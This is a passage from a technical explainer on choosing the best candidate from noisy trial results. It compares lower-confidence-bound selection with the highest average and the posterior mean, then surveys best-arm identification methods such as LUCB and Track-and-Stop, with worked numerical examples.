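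Wilson's 95% interval contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error implied by that true rate. Its lower end therefore stays below 1 even after a perfect score. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, a web article, recommends using this lower end to rank products by customer ratings. A product with 2 positive ratings out of 2 scores 0.34, while one with 100 out of 101 scores 0.95. *Bayesian Average Ratings*, a later article by the same author, calls this solution a "hack" that works because it roughly matches intuition. The regret proof gives a firmer reason to use lower bounds for a single final choice, but it needs intervals that hold for all candidates together, and a 95% Wilson interval covers only one candidate.

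**A low percentile of a Beta posterior.** For scores of 0 and 1, a Bayesian tester can start by treating all success rates as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the tester ranks candidates by, for example, its 5th percentile. One success in one trial gives 0.22. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) proves that the ε-quantile lies within

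1 / √( 4(n + 3) × min(ε, 1 − ε) )

of the posterior mean, so the penalty disappears as trials accumulate. It also proves that if every candidate's percentile is within η of its true value, the chosen candidate is at most 2η below the best. Here η has to cover the largest error in the whole field, so this guarantee, unlike that of the LCB rule, requires good tests of every candidate.

When the results influence the number of trials, the tester needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that this probability must apply to all sample sizes together. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at each sample size taken separately.

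The simplest way to build one, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) follows, applies Hoeffding's inequality at every n and divides the failure probability among all of them. Sample size n could get δ/(n(n + 1)), for instance, because these shares add up to δ. In the three-candidate example this widens A's radius from 0.09 to 0.16. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found narrower ones. For scores between 0 and 1 and an error probability α, one of their formulas becomes

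0.85 × √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α) ) / n ).

With α = δ/3 for each of the three candidates, A's radius is about 0.125. Howard and colleagues recommend more complicated formulas in practice, and report that their intervals can be at most twice as wide as ordinary bell-curve intervals over a very wide range of sample sizes.

The lower bounds for the three candidates, if every trial scores 0 or 1, are as follows.

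| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.69 | below 0 | 0.39 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wilson, 95% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Beta posterior, 5th percentile | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

All six methods pick A, but by very different margins. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors leaves A only 0.015 ahead of C, and subtracting just one would select B instead. The Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Howard rows allow for three candidates at once, while the other rows treat each candidate separately.

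### Equal numbers of trials

If every candidate has had n trials and the radius depends only on n, the rule subtracts the same amount from every sample mean, so the candidate with the highest mean also has the highest lower bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that adding an equal bonus preserves the order too, so the same candidate has the highest upper bound. All three regret limits then equal twice the common radius. A tester who gives every finalist the same number of trials can therefore choose by sample mean, and needs the radius only to report the uncertainty of the result.

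Wilson's lower bound and the Beta percentile also preserve the order, because with n fixed both rise with the number of successes. A lower bound based on the standard error can reverse the order. After 100 trials each, a candidate with three successes has a lower bound of −0.003 at 1.96 standard errors, so it ranks below a candidate with no successes, whose lower bound is 0.

When scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a penalty based on variance can change the choice more sensibly. Suppose X averages 0.70 over 400 trials with a standard deviation of 0.10, and Y averages 0.72 over 400 trials that each score 0 or 1. At K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein lower bounds are 0.66 for X and 0.63 for Y, so the rule picks X. Maurer and Pontil consider the objection that a noisy candidate's score is as likely to be too low as too high. They answer that if one of the best candidates has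 no variance, a variance penalty can make the loss shrink in proportion to 1/n, and they give a case in which choosing by the average alone can't do better than 1/√n.

Variance matters even more in an example from Zhang and colleagues with 10,000 candidates and one trial each. Half are good, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half are bad, with normally distributed scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a common radius of about 2.5, the LCB guarantee is empty and the rule just picks the highest score. In more than 99% of runs, at least one of the 5,000 bad candidates scores above 1.5, so the rule almost always picks a bad one. Drawing a candidate at random would give 0.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues' method starts from such random mixtures, whose value the tester can estimate well by pooling all 10,000 trials. The tester can't estimate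 a variance from a single trial, but if the variances were known, the LCB rule could use a radius of 1.4 for the good candidates and 2.5 for the bad ones, and would then nearly always choose a good one.

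## When does the rule choose better than the highest average, and when worse?

The lower-confidence-bound rule does better than the highest average when the best candidate has had many trials and any of a large number of barely tested rivals could get a higher average by luck. It does worse when the best candidate is barely tested. The tester doesn't know which case applies, so the choice of rule depends on what the tester believes about the barely tested candidates and how harmful a bad choice would be.

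Suppose an established game program has a true win rate of 60% and a newcomer has a true win rate of 70%. The established program has won 60% of 1,000 games, so with K = 2 and δ = 0.05 its lower bound is 0.553. The newcomer replaces it only if the newcomer's lower bound is higher.

| Newcomer's games | Wins it needs under LCB | Chance that LCB picks it | Chance that the highest average picks it |
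|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | impossible | 0% | 65% |
| 20 | 18 | 4% | 77% |
| 50 | 39 | 14% | 92% |
| 100 | 71 | 46% | 98% |
| 400 | 251 | over 99% | over 99% |

If the newcomer has played 50 games, the LCB rule loses 0.086 on average and the highest average loses 0.008.

Suppose instead that there are 100 newcomers, and each wins only half its games in the long run. After 50 games each, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one has won more than 60%, so choosing the highest average nearly always gives a program with a long-run win rate 0.10 lower than the established program's. The confidence radius now accounts for 101 candidates, and a newcomer needs 42 wins to replace the established program. The chance that any newcomer wins that many is less than one in 10,000.

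### Comparing the rules by their worst case

Xiao and colleagues studied a family of rules that covers both of these and the upper-bound rule as well. Each rule picks the candidate with the highest value of

μ̂_i + α/√n_i.

A negative α gives a lower-bound rule, zero gives the highest average, and a positive α gives an upper-bound rule. The numbers of trials are fixed, and no more trials are possible. For every α between the usual lower and upper confidence bounds, the expected regret is at most

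12 × √( ln(K/δ) / n_min ),

where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tested candidate and δ is a small number that depends on n_min and K. No rule of any kind can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min, because the least-tested candidate may be the best one. The two limits differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. In this loose sense all the rules are minimax optimal, which means that their largest possible regret is about as small as any rule can make it.

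This comparison is too coarse to guide a choice. For two candidates, the upper limit is above 1, and so is uninformative, until each has had about 200 trials. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (Joo, 2025) distinguishes the rules more sharply by deriving, without ignoring constants, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret for normally distributed estimates. With two treatments, that rule is to pick the highest average, even if one treatment's estimate is much noisier than the other's. With three or more treatments and unequal noise, the optimal rule requires stronger evidence to pick a noisily measured treatment. The LCB rule also penalizes noisy estimates, but it does so by a simple subtraction, which the optimal rule does not.

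A worst-case guarantee limits the largest regret, but *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) notes that this regret often occurs under extreme distributions that would be implausible in a real study. The guarantee also describes a procedure's average performance over repeated samples, so a policymaker can't use it to judge how good the recommendation from one particular sample is.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can be the best in every individual case, even up to a constant factor. Their proof uses two candidates and two situations, one in which candidate 1 is better and one in which candidate 2 is better by the same amount. A rule that favours candidate 1 does very well in the first situation and badly in the second. Choosing the highest average balances the two, but in each situation some rule that favours the better candidate has much smaller regret and still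 has an acceptable worst case. The ratio between the two regrets grows without limit as the number of trials increases.

This result matters little in practice, because both regrets in that ratio are tiny. In the construction with 100 trials for each candidate, the true means are 1 and 0, and choosing the highest average picks the worse candidate less than once in a trillion times. Making that error a thousand times rarer would bring no noticeable benefit.

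### When only some candidates have had many trials

The rules differ more usefully when some candidates have had many trials and the rest hardly any. Xiao and colleagues compared what each rule needs in order to do well:

- The lower-bound rule needs one good candidate with many trials.
- The upper-bound rule needs a good candidate such that every worse one has had many trials, so that none of them can look promising through lack of data.
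- The highest average needs a good candidate with many trials, and every candidate worse than it must have had many trials too.

They then supposed that m of the K candidates, drawn at random, have had unlimited trials and the others have had one each. The lower-bound rule has a smaller regret bound than either alternative unless the m well-tested candidates are the m worst. The chance of that is one in 252 with 10 candidates, five of them well tested, and one in two with two candidates, one of them well tested.

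These figures compare upper limits on regret, and a rule with a higher limit can still have lower regret in practice. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations. With two candidates, the lower-bound and upper-bound rules each had the smallest regret in half the cases. As the number of candidates grew, the lower-bound rule's share quickly approached 100%. The noise in a single trial was about twice as large as the range of true means, so lucky scores from barely tested candidates must have been common, which favors the lower-bound rule.

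In another set of simulations, 100 candidates had true means spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lower-bound rule did best when 30% of all trials went to either the best candidate or the tenth best. The upper-bound rule did best when the best candidate got only one trial in 10,000.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a criterion under which the lower-bound rule does better than the other two. It divides the regret in each case by the difficulty of estimating the best candidate's true mean when it is already known which candidate is best. They show that this difficulty is proportional to 1/√n_\*, where n_\* is the best candidate's number of trials. By this measure, the lower-bound rule's worst result grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials, while the other two rules have no such limit. The proof uses the kind of example described earlier, in which an inferior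 rival has had a single trial. In that example, the other two rules keep incurring regret however many trials the best candidate gets.

The criterion weights a loss more heavily the more trials the best candidate has had. The LCB guarantee is also stronger when the best candidate has had more trials, so the result restates this weighting more than it justifies it. The weighting makes little sense for a search that improves as it goes, because the best program may be the last one found and so have the fewest trials.

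### The highest posterior mean

A tester who has a prior, meaning a distribution that describes how true means vary across candidates, can skip worst cases altogether. For any candidate i, the expected regret given the results is

E[highest true mean | results] − E[μ_i | results].

The first term is the same whichever candidate the tester keeps, so expected regret is smallest for the candidate with the highest posterior mean (expected true mean). The argument holds only if the prior is correct and the tester is risk-neutral, valuing each extra point of the score equally.

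Suppose true win rates vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for shrinking a lead towards the field average is then equivalent to adding 100 games at a win rate of 0.60 to each program's record. This example compares an older program with a newer one, using Hoeffding's radius at K = 2 and δ = 0.05.

| Program | Games | Average | Lower bound | Posterior mean |
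|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 400 | 0.64 | 0.566 | 0.632 |
| Newer | 100 | 0.70 | 0.552 | 0.650 |

The LCB rule keeps the older program, although the newer one has the higher posterior mean. If the prior is right, the newer program has a 67% chance of being better. Keeping the older program has an expected regret of 0.027, three times that of keeping the newer one.

Shrinkage and the LCB penalty both lower a high score that comes from few trials, but the LCB penalty falls more slowly as trials accumulate. For a program that averages 0.10 above the field, shrinkage subtracts 0.05 after 100 games and only 0.001 after 10,000. The LCB penalty is 0.148 after 100 games and still 0.015 after 10,000. Shrinkage also raises scores that are below average. A program with no games has a posterior mean of 0.60, so it ranks above one that has averaged 0.55 over 400 games. The LCB rule never chooses an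 untested candidate over a tested one.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that the LCB rule is unsuitable for minimising regret when a prior is available. For each choice, they measure the level that its regret stays below with, say, 90% probability given the results. Their counterexample has one candidate with a known, modest value and several uncertain ones with higher posterior means. Suppose one program is known to win 60% of its games, and nine others each have a posterior mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the penalty is slightly more than two standard deviations, the rule picks the known program, even though each of the others has a 98% chance of being better. The tester then gives up an average of 0.10 in win rate compared with picking any one of the nine.

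Petrik and colleagues adjust the example to the size of the penalty, so it proves only that every penalty fails on some problem. Their simulations provide broader evidence, since they found no penalty that made the LCB rule beat the highest posterior mean in synthetic problems with a correct prior. Their own method beat both, partly because it can hedge against a large regret by choosing at random among several candidates. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports the same ranking of the two simpler rules, in theory and in simulation, for decisions that depend on the situation. That comparison, too, averages over problems drawn from the prior, where the posterior mean should win.

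### Risk aversion and an unknown prior

A chooser who isn't risk-neutral has a reason to subtract something. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, consider someone whose beliefs about each option follow a bell curve and whose satisfaction rises with the true value v as 1 − exp(−λv), where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of risk. This person should pick the option with the highest value of

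posterior mean − (λ/2) × posterior variance.

In the example with the older and newer programs, the older one is chosen only if λ exceeds 48. Someone with λ = 48 would prefer a guaranteed win rate of 0.515 to an even chance of 0.50 or 0.70. Few testers are that cautious, so ordinary risk aversion does not explain a penalty as large as Hoeffding's in this case.

The formula subtracts a multiple of the variance, while the LCB rule subtracts a multiple of the standard error. When the chooser can divide a budget freely among the options, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the risk-averse choice also maximises a lower bound with some suitable penalty. This can fail with a list of separate candidates. In their example, three options have estimates of 0, 1 and 2.5 and standard errors of 1, 2 and 3. A moderately risk-averse person prefers the middle option, but no LCB penalty would ever select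 it. The LCB rule does follow exactly, even for separate candidates, if the chooser dislikes both regret and any difference between the estimated and true value of what they chose, as would a manager who has to promise a result and then deliver it.

Others may care only about making a lower percentile of the true value as high as possible. Petrik and colleagues agree that maximising a lower bound is right for that goal. The choice then depends on the percentile. In the example, the older program has the higher 5th percentile of the posterior (0.595 to 0.592), but the newer one has the higher 10th percentile (0.605 to 0.603).

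Caution about the prior is a different motive. A tester who trusts no prior may still trust the confidence intervals, and can assume that each true mean lies at the worst point of its interval. Picking the best candidate under that assumption is the LCB rule. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, show how such a choice protects someone who has a safe alternative. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the safe option has a known loss of C. An analyst recommends a candidate together with an upper limit on its loss that holds with probability 1 − α. A person who accepts the recommendation only when this limit is at most C has an expected loss of no more than

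C + α(1 − C).

If the program now in use is known to win 60% of its games, C is 0.40. At α = 0.05 the expected loss is at most 0.43, so switching only on such a guarantee keeps the expected win rate at 57% or higher, whatever the distribution of true means.

Andrews and Chen also prove that any decision with such a guarantee can be matched or improved by preparing for the worst case within some confidence set. Both the LCB rule and the highest average are worst-case choices of this kind. The highest average corresponds to intervals with the same margin for every candidate, which must be wide enough for the least-tested one. The argument for the LCB rule is therefore that it usually offers a better guarantee. In an application that assigns questions to different language models, they found cases in which a model with a lower but more precise estimate had the better guarantee.

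### What the penalty costs

As the table at the start of this section shows, a newcomer that wins all ten of its games still can't replace a program that has won 60% of 1,000, and one with a true win rate of 70% needs about 100 games for an even chance of doing so. The rule also favors the candidate with more trials when the averages are equal. If two programs have both won 60% of their games, one over 1,000 games and the other over 100, their lower bounds are 0.553 and 0.452. The number of trials is useful evidence of quality if earlier testers gave more trials to candidates that did well, but if it only reflects how long a candidate has been around, the rule favors older candidates just for being older.

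The choice can also depend heavily on the size of the penalty. Chernozhukov and colleagues apply their version of the rule to eight American programs for adults, using estimates of the benefit that each dollar of net government spending brings. The highest estimate, 1.39, belongs to a set of employment services and has a standard error of 1.11. Medicaid for single adults has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. Their rule puts 97% of the budget into Medicaid and guarantees a return of at least 1.04 with 95% confidence, while the same bound for the employment services is −2.14. If the government had to fund a single program, the penalty would decide which one:

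| Penalty, in standard errors | Choice | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.014 | Employment services | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 0.014 to 0.61 | Job training | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.61 to 25.5 | Medicaid | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| Above 25.5 | Housing vouchers | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The rule chooses Medicaid at every conventional confidence level, so the choice is fairly stable here. It is less certain with shrinkage. Medicaid has the highest posterior mean if true returns have a standard deviation of 0.4 around the average of the eight estimates, but job training has the highest if the standard deviation is 0.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues say that no single penalty is right for every purpose, and suggest that decision makers could pick one by comparing the choices that different penalties produce.

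They also tested the rule in simulations based on three field experiments: incentives and reminders for vaccination in India, ways of saving for health costs in Kenya, and payments to rickshaw drivers in India for staying sober. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best policy's value. A "bad run" is one with regret at the 95th percentile.

| Outcome | Highest average: mean regret | LCB: mean regret | Highest average: bad run | LCB: bad run |
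|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots | 8.0% | 8.9% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Shots per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Health savings | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Days worked | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

For measles shots, the lower-bound rule does slightly worse on average but avoids the worst results, which is a good trade-off for anyone averse to risk. For health savings, it does worse both on average and in the worst cases, because the best of the 625 policies also has the least precise estimate. The simulations may somewhat understate how well the rule performs, since they treat the estimates from the experiments as the true values. A policy whose estimate was high partly by luck is then treated as the best, and such a policy tends to have a large standard error.

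### Reducing the cost

The most direct remedy is to test the newcomer more. After 400 games, a newcomer with a true win rate of 70% almost always replaces the established program. A different rule must assign those games, because choosing the highest lower bound would keep selecting the established program. When the tester will keep choosing and can see each result, *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* shows that the upper-bound rule is minimax optimal. More testing does not help someone who must decide now from existing results.

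A smaller penalty makes it easier for a newcomer to replace the established program. If the tester subtracts one standard error instead of Hoeffding's radius, the newcomer needs 33 wins in 50 games instead of 39, and its chance of replacing the established program rises from 14% to 78%. But the smaller penalty also removes most of the protection against lucky scores when there are many candidates. Among 100 newcomers that win only half their games on average, the chance that at least one reaches 33 wins is 81%. A small penalty is therefore much safer with a handful of candidates than with hundreds.

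With hundreds of candidates, a prior becomes a practical alternative because the tester can estimate it from the candidates' scores. Berman and colleagues find this approach most useful when there are many candidates whose true means plausibly come from one distribution, but it can underestimate a candidate that is far better than the rest.

That can lead the tester to reject an outstanding newcomer. Under the prior used above, suppose a newcomer has won 18 of 20 games and an older program has averaged 0.68 over 400. Their posterior means are 0.650 and 0.664, so the tester keeps the older program. Under this prior, a true win rate of 0.90 is practically impossible, since it is six standard deviations above the average. If the search has just made a real breakthrough, the prior is wrong, and only the highest average, of the three rules, would pick the newcomer.

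## How many evaluations does it take to identify the best candidate?

The number of trials needed depends mostly on the gaps between the candidates' true means, because halving a gap quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Suppose there are five candidates, and the second best has a true mean 0.05 below the best, while the other three are 0.2 below the best. Any method that has at most a 5% chance of error on every possible problem needs at least 2,200 trials on average in this case, and methods proven to meet that error limit need several times as many.

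The comparisons so far took the numbers of trials as given. In best-arm identification, the tester chooses them, and the problem comes in two forms. With fixed confidence, the tester sets a tolerated error probability δ and samples until the evidence is strong enough to meet it. With a fixed budget, the tester has a set number of trials and tries to minimize the error probability.

### Bechhofer's procedure

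Bechhofer's procedure of 1954 settles the number of trials in advance. The tester names the smallest lead worth detecting, d, and a confidence level. If scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, every candidate gets

n = 2h²σ²/d²

trials, and the highest average wins. The constant h rises slowly with the number of candidates and the confidence level. For five candidates and 95% confidence it is 2.16. With d = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation that scores between 0 and 1 can have, each candidate needs 934 trials, or 4,670 in total.

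This number is enough even in the worst case, where all four rivals are exactly d = 0.05 behind the best candidate. If three of them are 0.2 behind, most of their trials are unnecessary, but the procedure can't stop them early because it uses the results only at the end. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, credit Paulson (1964) with the first procedure that dropped candidates along the way.

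### Hardness

To tell a candidate from the best one, the tester needs confidence radii that are small compared with the gap. Since a radius shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trials, the trials needed grow as 1/Δ². Adding this up over the candidates gives the hardness of the problem:

H = Σ 1/Δ_i².

The best candidate has a gap of zero, but it needs trials too, so it counts with the smallest gap among its rivals.

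| Candidate | Gap used | 1/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 400 |
| Closest rival | 0.05 | 400 |
| Three others | 0.2 | 25 each |
| H | | 875 |

The top two candidates account for 800 of the 875, so adding a few more weak candidates would make the problem only slightly harder. Some researchers leave the best candidate out of the sum, which gives 475 here and never changes H by more than a factor of two. To get a number of trials, you multiply H by a constant and a logarithm of 1/δ, and the constant varies enormously from theorem to theorem.

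### LUCB: the leader against its strongest rival

In 2012, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proposed a fixed-confidence method called LUCB, for lower and upper confidence bounds. It works as follows:

1. Try every candidate once.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest sample mean, and the strongest rival, which has the highest upper bound among the rest.
3. If the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, stop and choose the leader.
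4. Otherwise, try both once more and return to step 2.

Suppose A has averaged 0.60 with a radius of 0.03, B 0.56 with a radius of 0.03, and C 0.45 with a radius of 0.11. B's upper bound is 0.59 and C's is 0.56, so B is the strongest rival. A's lower bound of 0.57 is below B's upper bound, so A and B each get another trial. C gets none until B's upper bound falls below 0.56, although the tester knows much less about C than about B.

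The rival has the highest upper bound among the other candidates, so if the leader's lower bound passes it and every interval contains its candidate's true score, the leader is the best candidate. The tester checks the bounds after every round, so the intervals have to be correct at all sample sizes simultaneously.

Jamieson and Nowak show why LUCB stops. Let c be the midpoint between the highest and second-highest true means. The best candidate is settled when its lower bound is above c, and any other candidate is settled when its upper bound is below c. If every interval contains its candidate's true mean, then the leader or the rival is unsettled in every round until LUCB stops. A candidate is settled by the time its interval's radius has shrunk to a quarter of its gap Δ_i, which takes a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ_i² times a logarithm. Each round runs at least one trial on an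 unsettled candidate, so the total number of trials is at most proportional to H times a logarithm.

A rule that always tries the candidate with the highest upper bound can also find the best one, but it gives the best candidate far more trials than the runner-up. With only two candidates, it is sensible to try both equally often until one is clearly ahead, as LUCB does.

### The fewest trials that could be enough

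Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, derived a lower limit that applies to every method with an error probability of at most δ on every problem. Their proof compares the true problem with an alternative in which a different candidate is best. In the true problem, the method must name the truly best candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. In the alternative, it may name that same candidate with probability at most δ. Its trials must therefore provide enough evidence to tell the two problems apart:

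Σ E[n_i] × d(μ_i, λ_i) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

Here λ_i is candidate i's true mean in the alternative, and d(μ_i, λ_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence one trial gives for μ_i over λ_i. For normal scores, it equals (μ_i − λ_i)²/(2σ²). The right-hand side is the same divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities δ and 1 − δ, and it equals 2.65 at δ = 0.05.

The inequality has to hold for every alternative, including the one that is hardest to rule out. The best a tester can do is divide the trials so that the hardest alternative becomes as easy to rule out as possible. If 1/T\* is the evidence per trial against it under this division, then

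expected number of trials ≥ T\* × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

For normal scores, the hardest way for candidate i to be as good as the best is for both to have the same true mean, somewhere between μ_i and the best mean. After n_1 trials of the best candidate and n_i of candidate i, the evidence against this is

n_1 n_i / (n_1 + n_i) × Δ_i² / (2σ²).

With σ = 0.5, T\* is about 839 in the five-candidate example, and the minimum at δ = 0.05 is about 2,220 trials.

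| Candidate | Best share | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 47.7% | 1,061 |
| Closest rival | 47.7% | 1,059 |
| Each of the three others | 1.5% | 34 |

A candidate with four times the gap of another is 16 times as easy to distinguish from the best. Because the best candidate has over 1,000 trials, 34 trials of the weaker one are enough. The most efficient split of trials makes every wrong verdict equally hard to rule out. If the evidence against one wrong verdict were stronger than the evidence against another, the tester could gain by moving some trials to strengthen the weaker evidence. Splitting the trials equally among the candidates would raise the minimum to 5,300.

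The best candidate takes part in every comparison, so it should usually get the most trials. If four rivals are equally far behind it, it should get twice as many trials as each of them. Exceptions can occur when the amount of noise depends on the mean. For success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate that the candidates should get 39%, 42% and 19% of the trials, so the second-best candidate gets the most.

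H still gives a good estimate of T\*. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that for normal scores, T\* is between 2σ²H and 4σ²H, or 438 to 875 in the example.

### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the true means, which the tester doesn't know, so Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates the shares as it goes. After each trial, it treats the sample means as the true means, calculates the best shares for them, and tries the candidate furthest behind its share. A good candidate with an unlucky start could get a tiny share and never recover, so the method also sets a minimum. With K candidates and t trials so far, any candidate with fewer than √t − K/2 trials gets the next one. For five candidates, the minimum after 10,000 trials is about 98 each.

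The method stops when the evidence for the leader over every rival, calculated from the sample means, exceeds a threshold. For scores of 0 and 1, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the threshold

ln( 2t(K − 1)/δ )

keeps the error probability at or below δ. It does so for any way of dividing the trials, so a tester who gives all candidates equal turns can also use it. With a suitable threshold, the average number of trials divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T\* as δ goes to zero, so no method can do better in this limit.

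*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) reports that Track-and-Stop needed about half as many trials as the best existing methods in Garivier and Kaufmann's experiments at δ = 0.1. Much of the gain seems to come from the stopping rule, since a method that drops weak candidates nearly matched Track-and-Stop when Garivier and Kaufmann added the rule to it. A rule based on separate intervals, like LUCB's, allows for the leader's average being a full radius too high while the rival's is a full radius too low. Testing the difference between the two averages directly takes about half as many trials when both candidates have been tried equally often.

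### How loose the guarantees are

The next table gives figures for the five-candidate example at δ = 0.05. In a "typical run", the sample means equal the true means. The LUCB run uses the radius of Howard and colleagues, which holds at all sample sizes.

| Figure | Trials |
|---|---|
| Minimum average for any method | 2,200 |
| Track-and-Stop, typical run with a smaller, unproven threshold | 4,400 |
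| Track-and-Stop, typical run with the proven threshold | 12,100 |
| LUCB, typical run | 17,000 |
| LUCB, limit from the midpoint argument | 149,000 |
| LUCB, limit from its original analysis | 765,000 |

The last figure comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, who report that the original analysis bounds the number of trials by 292 × H × ln(1/δ) when δ is small. A typical run takes 17,000 trials, so there is no reason to plan for 765,000. Even the proven threshold for Track-and-Stop is very cautious. Garivier and Kaufmann recommend ln((ln t + 1)/δ) instead, although they couldn't prove it valid, and found that even with this threshold the algorithm stopped later than necessary.

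A better theoretical growth rate can also fail to help in practice. Much research has dealt with very small gaps at a fixed δ, where the number of trials must grow as (1/Δ²) × ln ln(1/Δ). One elimination method achieves this rate, but in simulations by Jamieson and Nowak it barely beat giving every candidate equal turns, because its constants were so large. Jamieson and Nowak describe their versions of LUCB and simple elimination as very good in practice, although both are a factor of ln K above the best possible rate.

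### Fixed budget

Suppose the tester has T trials and knows the gaps. One good plan is to give each candidate a share proportional to 1/Δ_i², which comes to T/(HΔ_i²) trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, each inferior candidate then matches or beats the best one's average with probability at most exp(−T/H). The error probability is therefore at most

(K − 1) × exp(−T/H).

In the example, this falls to 5% at about 3,800 trials, and every additional 2,000 or so cut it by a factor of ten. With equal shares, the same inequality gives 5% at about 6,000 trials.

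A tester who doesn't know the gaps can use successive rejects, a pruning method whose guarantee has an extra factor of ln K in the denominator of the exponent. Many researchers expected someone to find a method without this factor, because fixed-confidence methods don't need it when δ is small. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that this is impossible. For any method, there are problems on which the error probability is at least of the order of

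exp( −T / (H ln K) ).

Their proof uses K related problems. In the first, one candidate has a success rate of 0.5 and the others are at different distances below it. In each of the remaining problems, one of the lower candidates is moved to the same distance above 0.5, which makes it the best. The problems differ in hardness. To reach an error of exp(−T/H) on a given problem, the tester must give its altered candidate a certain share of the trials, before knowing which problem is the real one. With suitable distances, these shares add up to about ln K times the budget, so at least one candidate gets too few trials. With fixed confidence, by contrast, a tester who discovers that the problem is hard can run more trials.

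The constants make this theorem useless for planning. With five candidates and a hardness of 475 (calculated without the best candidate), the theorem first applies at about 2,850 trials. At that point, it guarantees only that the error probability can't always be below 10⁻⁶⁴⁸.

The fixed-confidence setting lets a test stop early, which saves trials when the tester knows the two true means but not which candidate has which. Wald's sequential test then needs about a quarter of the trials that a fixed-length test does. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears when the means are unknown. For two candidates with normal scores and known variances, the fixed-confidence and fixed-budget settings need the same number of trials at very small error probabilities. For two candidates whose scores are either 0 or 1, the best fixed-budget method for a given problem needs fewer trials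 than fixed confidence does.

### No single best method

With fixed confidence, Track-and-Stop reaches the theoretical limit on every problem as δ goes to zero. *Open Problem* (Qin, 2022) asked whether a fixed budget also has a limit that one method reaches on every problem, and whether any method is never worse than giving each candidate equal turns. Qin also explained that two natural guesses for the limit are wrong in general: the fixed-confidence limit T\*, and the rate achieved by someone who knows the true means and fixes each candidate's best share of the evaluations in advance.

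Estimating the shares can go wrong. If a tester uses a tenth of the budget to estimate them, the chance of a badly misleading start falls only as fast as that tenth of the trials allows. A bad start usually just means more trials when the confidence is fixed, but it can determine the error probability when the budget is fixed. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, add that adaptive methods are hard to analyse because the averages influence how many trials each candidate gets, which in turn affects how reliable the averages are.

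Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proved that no method is best everywhere for two candidates with scores of 0 and 1. For normal scores, the proof needed at least 380 billion candidates. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, reduced this number to three and covered many other score distributions. For any method whose error goes to zero on every problem, there is a problem on which the error falls more slowly than it would for someone who knew the means and fixed the best shares. To reach the same very small error, the method needs more trials by a factor of at least

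1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed over j from 3 to K.

This means 17% more trials with three candidates, 42% more with five, and about 3.5 times as many with 100.

Goldberger starts with a problem whose gaps differ by huge factors and creates several variants. In one, the top two candidates swap places. In each of the others, a different lower candidate moves to the top. Detecting each change requires testing different candidates, so a tester who doesn't know which change to expect has to spread the budget among them. Because the gaps are extreme, the result doesn't show how much a good method loses on ordinary problems. A loss of 17% or 42% would also be small compared with the looseness of most guarantees.

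The answer to Qin's second question depends on the case. Goldberger reports that in 2025, Imbens and colleagues found an elimination method that beats equal turns for three or more candidates with normal scores of equal variance. For two candidates with scores of 0 and 1, no method always does at least as well as equal turns and sometimes does better.

### Turning a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one

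Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that a fixed budget makes the problem harder by at most logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the results of Carpentier and Locatelli and of Goldberger, because the losses they proved are logarithmic in K.

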